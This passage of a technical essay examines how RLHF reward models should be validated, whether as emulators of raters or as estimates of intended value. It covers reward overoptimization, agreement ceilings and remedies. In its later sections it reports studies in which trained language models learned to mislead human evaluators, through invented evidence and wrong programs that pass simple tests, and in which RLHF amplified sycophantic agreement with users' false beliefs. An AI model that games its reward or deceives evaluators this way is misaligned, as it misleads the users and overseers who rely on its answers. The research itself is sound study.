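All these faults are mismatches between the network and the raters. The raters' judgments can also differ from the intended value, and even a perfect emulator would copy that difference. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models that rely on surface cues that do predict the chosen answer in their training data. An emulator of that data should use those cues. The paper's method removes the unwanted reliance by estimating how each training pair affects performance on a separate benchmark, then reweighting the pairs and retraining. The new network is deliberately a worse emulator of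 the original data. The justification for the change is the benchmark, which represents someone's view of what the scores should track.

Statisticians who work with simulators sometimes divide this kind of gap into internal and external discrepancy. They can investigate internal discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator, for example by varying a quantity that a climate model normally holds fixed and seeing how much the output changes. External discrepancy is the error that remains however they run the simulator, so they need real-world observations or expert judgement to estimate it.

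When the simulator is a rater, a developer can run such experiments by changing the conditions of the comparison. For example, the two medical summaries split raters evenly because nobody checked the dose. Suppose the developer asks the raters again, giving them ten more minutes and a copy of the drug's label, and 90% now choose the correct summary. The first answers were clearly sensitive to haste. The experiment measures only how much the answers change, so someone still has to judge whether the second set is better.

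On the parameter reading, the simulator is the choice formula, and trying a different one takes almost no effort. But agreement between the results can be falsely reassuring. If we fit the three answers by least squares on the log odds instead of the usual loss, the scores are 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. Both fits wrongly put B first because both assume that raters are equally attentive to every pair. A developer would have to vary the raters' attention rather than the formula to expose the mistake.

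External discrepancy is harder to deal with. If a proof is too long for any rater to follow, a developer would need something other than a rater's opinion, such as a program that checks each step, to find an error in it.

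## What it takes to validate a reward model under each reading

To validate an emulator, statisticians compare its predictions with the simulator's output. Under the emulator reading, a reward model is valid if it predicts, with suitable confidence, how raters would choose among the answers it will have to score. Under the parameter reading, it must also be right about what underlies those choices, and predicting them correctly under unchanged conditions can't show that it is.

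### How statisticians test an emulator

*Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (Bastos and O'Hagan, 2009) begins validation with fresh runs of the simulator. A Gaussian-process emulator of a deterministic simulator reproduces its training runs exactly, so it has no errors on those runs to examine. The fresh runs should cover every part of the input space where someone plans to use the emulator, since it may work well in some regions and badly in others.

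For each fresh run, Bastos and O'Hagan divide the prediction error by the emulator's standard deviation for that prediction. This standardized error should seldom exceed 2 in either direction. A single large error may be a local problem, which they can investigate with a few more runs nearby, while several errors of the same sign in one region suggest that the predictions there are too high or too low. They also check that about 95% of the outputs fall inside the emulator's 95% intervals.

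These checks ignore the fact that errors at neighbouring inputs tend to go together. The Mahalanobis distance takes it into account:

$$D = (y - m)^\top V^{-1} (y - m)$$

Here $y$ is the list of fresh outputs, $m$ is the list of predictions, and $V$ is the emulator's covariance matrix, which gives the uncertainty of each prediction and how strongly their errors should be correlated. For a sound emulator, the average value of $D$ equals the number of fresh runs. Suppose two predictions each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the errors are +1 and −1. Each error is unremarkable alone, and their squares add up to 2, as expected. But errors this strongly correlated should usually have the same sign, so $D$ is 20.

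Bastos and O'Hagan give an example with a simple two-input simulator, 20 training runs and 25 fresh ones. The squared standardized errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, far above the expected 25. The problem seemed to come partly from having too few training runs at low values of one input. Adding runs reduced the conflict considerably.

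Emulators of noisy simulators need further checks. Baker, Challenor and Eames (2019), in *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators*, built an emulator that overestimated a simulator's noise and missed most of the shape of its average output. The standard tests, on 50 fresh runs at 50 different inputs, found nothing clearly wrong, because errors in the average look small beside exaggerated noise. Baker and colleagues then used the same number of runs for five repeats at each of ten inputs. Two of the ten averages now fell outside their 95% ranges, one by an amount expected about once in a thousand times. Nine of the ten sample variances were lower than the emulator predicted. They recommend four runs at each input, or two if runs take a lot of computation.

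### The same tests with raters

For a reward model, the fresh runs are new comparisons, and the region of use is whatever the policy will write during training. Comparisons held out from the original dataset mostly cover answers the starting model writes, so they test the reward model only where training begins.

Standardized errors are less useful for single comparisons, because each comparison has only two possible labels. If the network gives an answer a 70% chance of being picked, the standardized error is 0.65 if the rater picks it and −1.53 otherwise. No single label can produce an error beyond 2 unless the network gave one answer more than an 80% chance. We therefore have to add up the errors over groups of comparisons. In 400 independent comparisons with a 70% prediction, raters should pick the favoured answer about 280 times, give or take 9. If they pick it 320 times, the network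 is wrong about that group, even though no individual error is larger than 1.53 in either direction.

The counterpart of interval coverage is probability calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and raters' actual choices. Published tests often measure something slightly different. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 27 percentage points for a baseline model on the benchmark RewardBench, and 5 points for its best model. *WildReward* (2026) fits a rescaling of its score differences on half of a test set and finds a gap below 3 points on the other half. Both compare confidence with labels that mark one answer as right. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time would pass such a test even if raters split 60 to 40 on the same pairs, where an emulator of raters should predict 60%.

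Miscalibration can often be repaired. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) groups a preference model's predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin, which brings overconfident predictions closer to the data. This is a simple improvement on the emulator reading, but on the parameter reading it changes the claimed differences in value, which requires an explanation of why the new differences are closer to the truth.

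A counterpart to the Mahalanobis distance is to look for errors that related comparisons share. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates that a reward model implies for different language models with win rates from human votes in Chatbot Arena, and finds that reward models systematically overvalue some models' answers. *RMGAP* (2026) checks whether a reward model ranks answers consistently across paraphrases of a prompt. A reward model can pick the best answer and still fail this check. Its errors on two versions of a prompt should move together, like those of the two correlated predictions, so opposite errors are a warning even when both are small.

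Baker and colleagues' separate test of the noise doesn't apply directly, because the probability of a yes-or-no choice also determines its variance. But repeated judgments of the same pair are still useful because they show how much accuracy is possible.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose that in every pair, 80% of raters prefer one answer. Two raters chosen at random agree if both pick the majority's answer or both pick the other, so they agree

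$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

or 68% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's answer matches a single rater's label 80% of the time, and no model can do better on average. If a model picks the majority's answer in a share $m$ of the pairs, its accuracy is $0.8m + 0.2(1-m)$. An accuracy of 78% therefore means that it found the majority's answer in about 97% of pairs, which is close to perfect emulation of the raters' verdicts. With only one label per pair, nobody could tell this model from one that scores 78% when 100% is possible.

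The 68% is the accuracy of one rater used to predict another, which researchers sometimes mistake for a ceiling on a model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports that its experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs and treats this as a practical upper bound for its model, which reached 65.7%. The true ceiling for predicting a single expert's label is somewhere between 71.4% and 82.7%, so the model could be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below it. The ceiling is lowest if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

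Majority verdicts have a higher ceiling than single labels, because voting averages out some of the noise. In the 80% example, a perfect model would match the majority of three raters 90% of the time and the majority of five 94% of the time.

Such ceilings are easy to get wrong. In the *TASTE* dataset (2026), five designers vote on each pair of AI-generated designs, and an average of 74.1% of votes go to the winning design. The paper uses this figure as a ceiling and calls any accuracy above 78% suspect. But each vote is compared with a majority it helped to decide, so even five designers who flipped coins would average 69%. If the designers' real preferences split in the same proportion on every pair, a 74.1% average would imply a split of about 69 to 31, and a perfect model would match the panel's majority about 82% of the time.

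Splitting the raters into two groups avoids the circularity. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) had fifteen listeners compare each pair of synthetic speech clips. For clips from commercial systems, individual listeners agreed with the majority 76% of the time on pairs with a clear majority. But when the researchers split the fifteen at random, the two halves' majorities matched only 53% of the time, so there was hardly any shared preference to emulate. On an older dataset with more audible flaws, the halves matched 81% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) likewise finds that an informal human ceiling changes substantially with the method used to estimate it.

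Some researchers also use the noise to estimate agreement with the truth. *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, converts a model's 60.3% agreement with human judges into an estimated 68.9% agreement with the correct verdicts. This is a form of the parameter reading, since it assumes that each case has a correct verdict and that judges depart from it at random, all at the same rate. But *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) warns that disagreement on subjective tasks is partly a real difference in judgment and only partly error. And if most raters overlook the same wrong dose in a medical summary, their mistake is counted as the correct verdict.

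Accuracy near the ceiling doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. In the 80% example, a model that gives every majority answer a 99% chance is as accurate as one that gives it 80%, but its average loss is 0.93 instead of 0.50.

### What recovering a value would take

Under the parameter reading, the most direct test is to start with a known reward and check whether the method recovers it. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel behaviour, generates 100 artificial datasets from its own model with known parameters, fits the model to each and compares the estimates with the true values. Recovery can succeed for some parameters and fail for others. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, recovery varied considerably, and the correlation between recovered and true values was 0.71 for envy.

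The artificial travellers in the travel study were built to obey its assumptions about how people think. Successful recovery therefore shows that the fitting procedure works and that the data would be informative enough if the choice model were true. It isn't evidence that the assumptions hold for real data, though the study treats it as such. The same limit applies to *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), where simulated people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula that the learning method also assumes. A harder test would use synthetic raters who break the assumed formula, such as Xing's raters with uneven attention, who led a Bradley–Terry model to rank the second-best answer first.

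Real people can take such a test if someone teaches them the reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), experimenters taught people a reward function, then asked which of two stretches of behaviour they preferred. They compared two choice models. In one, people choose the stretch with more total reward, and in the other, they choose the one that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. The total-reward model best predicted the choices of people trained to use it. The right choice model may therefore depend partly on training and instructions, which helps a developer who can train raters but makes it risky to apply one group's formula to another. The experimenters acknowledge that some of the training may just have taught people more about the reward.

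Nobody can teach raters the true value of an essay in advance, so other evidence has to come from changing the conditions under which they judge. A choice model that attributes part of a preference to an answer's coming first predicts that the preference will shrink or reverse when the answers swap places, while a model based on quality alone predicts no change. Giving raters more time or expert help allows the same kind of test. Xing's three explanations for a 57% preference predict different results for raters who pay full attention, and a hundred careful judgments would usually be enough to choose among them. The analyst has to make the prediction before seeing the new judgments, because almost any result will fit if the estimated value can be changed afterward.

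An emulator of hurried raters doesn't have to pass these tests, because raters with more time or an expert beside them are a different simulator. A developer may be able to afford a few hundred considered judgments but not a hundred thousand, which makes it hard to train on them directly instead of inferring anything, as supporters of the emulator reading might propose. A few hundred are still enough to check whether scores inferred from hurried choices agree with them. This test relies on the normative assumption that people judge better after reflection, and experts who have reflected may continue to disagree.

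Held-out accuracy can't replace any of this. The held-out labels come from the same raters under the same conditions, so all three explanations of the 57% preference predict them equally well. A larger test set only measures that shared prediction more precisely. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether comparisons support any meaningful numerical reward beyond the order of the answers. If that doubt is right, a parameter test should check only the order, not the distances between rewards.

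Benchmarks with built-in right answers come closer to testing value. RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses, plants errors in some answers and polishes the style of others to test whether a reward model ranks substance above style. A reward model that accurately emulated raters swayed by style would do badly on it. A good score is evidence that the reward tracks correctness for the kinds of errors in the benchmark, but it is little evidence about kindness or taste.

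### How far accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers mostly want to know which reward model will train the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well benchmark accuracy predicts this. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factuality, mathematics, safety and other topics. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one acceptable answer above three others, so guessing earns 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

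Accuracy on the benchmark predicted performance in best-of-N selection well. A fixed language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Across the reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

The results were different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But among reward models suited to the policy, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark trained policies of about the same quality, averaging near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different model family than the policy or had learned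 from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Other results support the first half of that conclusion. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), untrained reward models predicted human preferences at close to chance, and training a policy on one made the policy worse. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) found that the more accurate of two reward models produced the better search agent. Training with it raised the share of highly rated results from 19% to 40%, about 10 points more than training with the other.

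Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a pair for which accuracy gave no warning. Both were generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
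| Effect on the policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs. Lai and colleagues think the difference came from the reward models' reasons for their verdicts. RRM-32B more often picked the right answer because of a superficial feature, such as a bulleted list, so the policy could learn to produce bulleted lists. They therefore propose a fidelity score, which counts a correct verdict only if its critique also matches a reference critique. Across the reward models they tested, this score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

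That contrast depends heavily on the one collapsed run. For the six other trained policies whose final scores Lai and colleagues list, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.80 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but six policies are too few to measure the difference precisely. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote the reference critiques and then judged whether other critiques matched them. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a sound but different reason could count as a failure.

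Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy is a flawed measure because it treats all errors alike. In their simplified model, training pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If the reward model misjudges two answers that both score below average, the policy will tend to stop producing either, so the error is usually harmless. An error on an answer that the policy almost never produces also has little effect.

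Some errors even help the policy learn. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1, and the policy starts by writing the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. With perfectly accurate rewards, the initial push towards the mediocre answer is 89 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy comes to write mostly the mediocre answer and may take very long to switch to the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy reaches the best answer sooner.

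Shang and colleagues turned this into a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every answer that should have lost scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward, so these experiments measure improvement by that model's standard. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

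The test also has to match the people whose judgments matter. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers in which only one meets a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model got 76% right in its best category, without seeing the user's history. Rankings on this benchmark correlated at 0.37 with the quality of policies trained by reinforcement learning, against 0.14 or less for two earlier personalized benchmarks. With only six reward models to rank, though, 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The roughly one thousand pairs behind each accuracy figure, which Ma and colleagues point to, don't make up for having so few models.

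Some developers don't choose between the two readings and instead judge a reward model by the policy it trains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three reinforcement learning recipes by scoring the policy in a separate arena during training. With the first recipe, the scores peaked early and collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. With the second, they levelled off, and with the third, they kept improving. The reward model's own scores would have been an unreliable guide, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that they can keep rising while an independent judge's ratings fall.

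### Which reading do these results embarrass?

R-Align seems to count against the emulator reading, because two reward models predicted the recorded verdicts about equally well but only one could safely replace the raters. A supporter would reply that nobody had tested either model properly. Bastos and O'Hagan ask for new simulator runs wherever the emulator will be used, which here means new human judgments of the answers the policy wrote during training. Malik and colleagues' mismatched prompts fit this reply well. If the reply is right, new human comparisons collected midway through the two training runs should show RRM-32B's accuracy falling before or during the collapse. If its accuracy held up, that would be strong evidence against the emulator reading.

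The fidelity scores don't favour either reading by much. The better teacher more often recognized what made an answer good, which supporters of the parameter reading would expect if a reward model's job is to estimate value. But raters also produce critiques, so predicting those critiques can count as fuller emulation.

Shang and colleagues' result is awkward for both readings, because a perfect estimate of value can train a policy more slowly than a flawed one, and so can a perfect forecast of choices. Defenders of either reading can fairly answer that a measurement may be correct and still make a poor training signal, but then they can't use a well-trained policy as proof that their reading is right.

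The experiments do discredit treating held-out accuracy as sufficient validation. It falls short of the standard for an emulator because it ignores confidence and is usually measured on the wrong set of answers, and it barely tests whether a reward model meets the standard for an inferred parameter.

| Test | What a pass shows about an emulator | What a pass shows about an inferred value |
|---|---|---|
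| Held-out accuracy near the noise ceiling | It finds the majority's answer on familiar kinds of pairs | Very little, since rival values predict the same choices |
| Predicted probabilities match choice frequencies | Its confidence is right on average | The choice formula fits, whatever the scores mean |
| No shared errors across paraphrases or answers from one source | It has no hidden bias in those groups | One scale works across those groups |
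| Fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers | It works where training is using it | The fit extends to new answers |
| Recovery of a known reward from synthetic raters | The fitting procedure works | The data would suffice if the choice model were true |
| Recovery of a reward taught to real people | Nothing it needs | The choice model suits those people and that task |
| Predicting choices with more time, expert help or swapped order | It also covers raters under those conditions | The model has separated value from that influence |
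| Agreement with considered judgment | The raters it copies were a good choice | The scores track the intended value, if reflection improves judgment |
| Accuracy on planted errors | The raters it copies usually catch such errors | The scores track correctness for those errors |
| A good policy after training | It was useful with that policy and method | The same, and no more |

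## What changes when a policy is optimized against the model

Optimization changes which of a reward model's errors matter. A policy in training moves towards whatever scores highest, and an answer can score highest because it is good, because raters overrate it, or because the network overestimates how much raters would like it. If $V$ is an answer's intended value, $h$ the rater's judgment of it and $r$ the model's score, the total error is

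$$V - r = (V - h) + (h - r)$$

Call $V - h$ the rater gap and $h - r$ the emulator gap. Someone building an emulator tracks only the emulator gap and is finished when it reaches zero. Someone estimating the intended value as a parameter wants to close both. The subtraction needs all three quantities on one scale, which comparisons alone don't supply, so the numbers here are only an illustration:

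| Answer | Intended value | Rater's judgment | Model score | Rater gap | Emulator gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 6 | −6 | +2 |

A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer picks B, which is worth 4, although A is worth 5. Suppose the developers notice that the network overrates B, collect more comparisons and retrain until the scores match the raters' judgments exactly. A, B and C now score 5, 4 and 8, so the policy picks C, which is worth 2. C might be a confident answer with a mistake that raters miss.

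The repair made the error larger because the two gaps have opposite signs. The raters overrated C by 6 points, but the network underestimated their rating by 2, so its score was only 4 points too high. A perfect emulator would reproduce the full 6-point error.

I chose these numbers to make that happen, and others would give the opposite result. If raters had judged C at 4.5, the perfect emulator would have led the policy to A. Better emulation helps whenever the raters' favourite answer is better than the one the network scores highest, which is probably the usual case when raters are competent. The example shows only that closing the emulator gap isn't guaranteed to help.

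### When a larger model plays the rater

Researchers can study the emulator gap on its own by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. The rater gap is then zero by design. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

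The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

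Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would still add half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the training data, much as the straight line fitted to O'Hagan's machine fails at high effort. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually reaches a point where extra length no longer helps.

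More comparisons reduced the problem, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true scores of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the average gain in true score is at most

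$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than find the best of the relevant answers that someone compared, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If $p$ were 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

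This also suggests that the divergence allowed during optimization should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units. Stopping earlier leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two logarithmic rules apart for that proxy, although the square root fit better for the larger ones. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already generated, so the rule still needs to be tested with a policy in training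 and with human raters.

### A small average error and a large loss

A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still lead a policy badly astray. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except one in 10,000, which is worth nothing but gets the top score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, and fewer than one in 5,000 random pairs would expose the fault. Best-of-$N$ selection picks the worthless answer whenever it appears among the $N$ candidates:

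| Candidates drawn | Chance of picking a worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the starting policy's answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $C$ measure coverage, or how far a good policy's answers are concentrated where the starting policy seldom goes. It is 1 if the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. Once $N$ is large enough, the regret of best-of-$N$ compared with the good policy is at most a constant times

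$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

As the number of candidates grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to be among them, and the second grows because one of them is more likely to have a badly inflated score. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof couldn't remove the second term.

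For any method of using the scores, there is a true reward and a reward model with root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ for which the regret is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If $C$ is 400, that is $5\varepsilon$. These are worst cases, and real reward models may do better, but they explain why low error on the starting policy's answers can't guarantee a good policy. The weak link between benchmark accuracy and the quality of trained policies had already suggested this problem.

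The theorem applies to both readings. If $r$ estimates the raters' judgments, the loss is in what raters would approve. If $r$ estimates the intended value, the loss is in that value, and a rare mistake by a rater can do the same damage as one by the network.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Gao and colleagues noted that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that mismatch with human evaluators on tasks that have known answers. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

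| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators thought of while still being wrong. Wrong outputs also misled evaluators into confidently marking them correct.

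The programming result is the clearest evidence about the rater gap. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This rule emulated the evaluators well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators, while actual correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. A more accurate emulator would have had the same weakness, because the evaluators also relied on simple tests.

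It is harder to say which gap caused the reading results. The task-specific reward model learned from judgments people made without a time limit, but the evaluators had 3 minutes. The policy may have found flaws that the reward model happens to share with hurried readers, rather than flaws in the judgments it learned from. The experiments also used models with about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models.

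### Turning a mild preference into a strong habit

A small rater gap can have a large effect once a policy optimizes against it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse models that agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. They assume unlimited comparisons and a network that can fit any scores. Under these assumptions, the emulator gap is zero when the Bradley–Terry formula also describes the raters, which is the reverse of the experiments with gold models.

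As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales, where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. It follows that

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds of agreeing} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the starting policy's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over the correcting ones. Training increases sycophancy exactly when $m_1$ is larger.

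Suppose raters choose answers that agree with a false belief over answers that correct it 62% of the time, a difference of 0.5 in log odds, and the starting policy agrees with 30% of false beliefs. If all agreeing answers score the same and all correcting answers score the same, a policy trained with $\tau = 1$ agrees 41% of the time, and one trained with $\tau = 0.1$ agrees 98% of the time. In both cases, the emulator's prediction that raters choose agreement 62% of the time is still correct.

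Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They added a user's mistaken opinion or challenge to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. When they scored these answers with public reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-$N$ selection made sycophancy more common on those questions as $N$ grew, and less common on the rest.

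So optimization doesn't always encourage sycophancy, and it should reduce sycophancy on most of these questions. The experiment scored answers with reward models rather than asking the people whose choices had trained them, so some of the preference for agreement could be the models' own error. However, Shapira and colleagues cite evidence from Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness.

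### Which remedies close which gap

| Remedy | Emulator gap | Rater gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels on the policy's answers | Shrinks it where the policy now is | Leaves it, and may expose more of it |
| Uncertainty estimates and ensembles | Steer the policy away from doubtful scores | Miss mistakes that raters make consistently |
| Penalties for drifting | Limit how far the policy can exploit it | Limit how far the policy can exploit it |
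| Better-informed raters | Reopen it until the network learns the new judgments | Shrink it |
| Explicit models of rater error | Leave it | Subtract it, if the model of the error is right |

Collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers is the closest counterpart in RLHF to the sequential refinement of emulators that Collins and colleagues describe. Statisticians can add simulator runs where a Gaussian process is least certain, whereas new comparisons in RLHF should mostly cover the answers the policy now writes, because those are the answers whose scores matter most.

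But the policy also makes the reward model harder to refine. Retraining the reward model changes which answers score highest, so the policy moves again, often to answers that nobody has labelled. By contrast, when statisticians emulate a climate code over a fixed range of inputs, improving the emulator doesn't change that range.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this process for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers, retrained the proxy and optimized a policy against it. The best approach pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each time. The gold score fell below zero after one round once the divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive after four rounds.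 The improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Gao and colleagues had used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict diminishing returns from adding rounds. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model each time, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 times $\beta d$, a third round adds 0.41 and a fourth adds 0.29. Wolf and colleagues' best method doesn't directly test this prediction because it restarted the policy instead of letting the distance accumulate. They also found restarting safer, because policies that continued from an overoptimized state often failed to recover.

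Fresh labels from human raters would correct the network's mistake about B but not the raters' mistake about C. If raters approve an incorrect program because it passes their tests, training the network on their labels for more such programs teaches it to score them highly too.

**Uncertainty estimates and ensembles.** Differences between several reward models' scores can reveal which scores are doubtful. If two models both give A a score of 5, but one gives B a 7 and the other gives it a 3, a policy that maximizes the lower score picks A. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did little better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to the results from pooling the data. Ensembles take more memory and computation, which is one reason *Mitigating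 Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* proposes a single model with uncertain factors instead.

Neither approach can detect an error that all the raters share. Reward models trained on the same hurried judgments will all give C an 8, and more data will make them more confident. A Bayesian model of the rater's values has the same problem if its choice model has no term for the mistake.

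The usual penalty on divergence from the starting policy limits the damage from both gaps, but it doesn't correct any score. In the sycophancy example, raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 98% to 41%, still above the original 30%. The penalty also holds back good changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

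The form of the penalty matters too. Huang and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which makes an answer's probability grow linearly with its score instead of exponentially. Suppose the reward model that overrates one answer in 10,000 scores all the others 0.5. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the usual policy gives the worthless answer 69% of the time, and the chi-squared policy gives it 0.1% of the time. The same penalty strength isn't equally strict under both divergences, but the chi-squared version limits much more tightly how far any one score can raise an answer's probability. Huang and colleagues prove that their method's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows.

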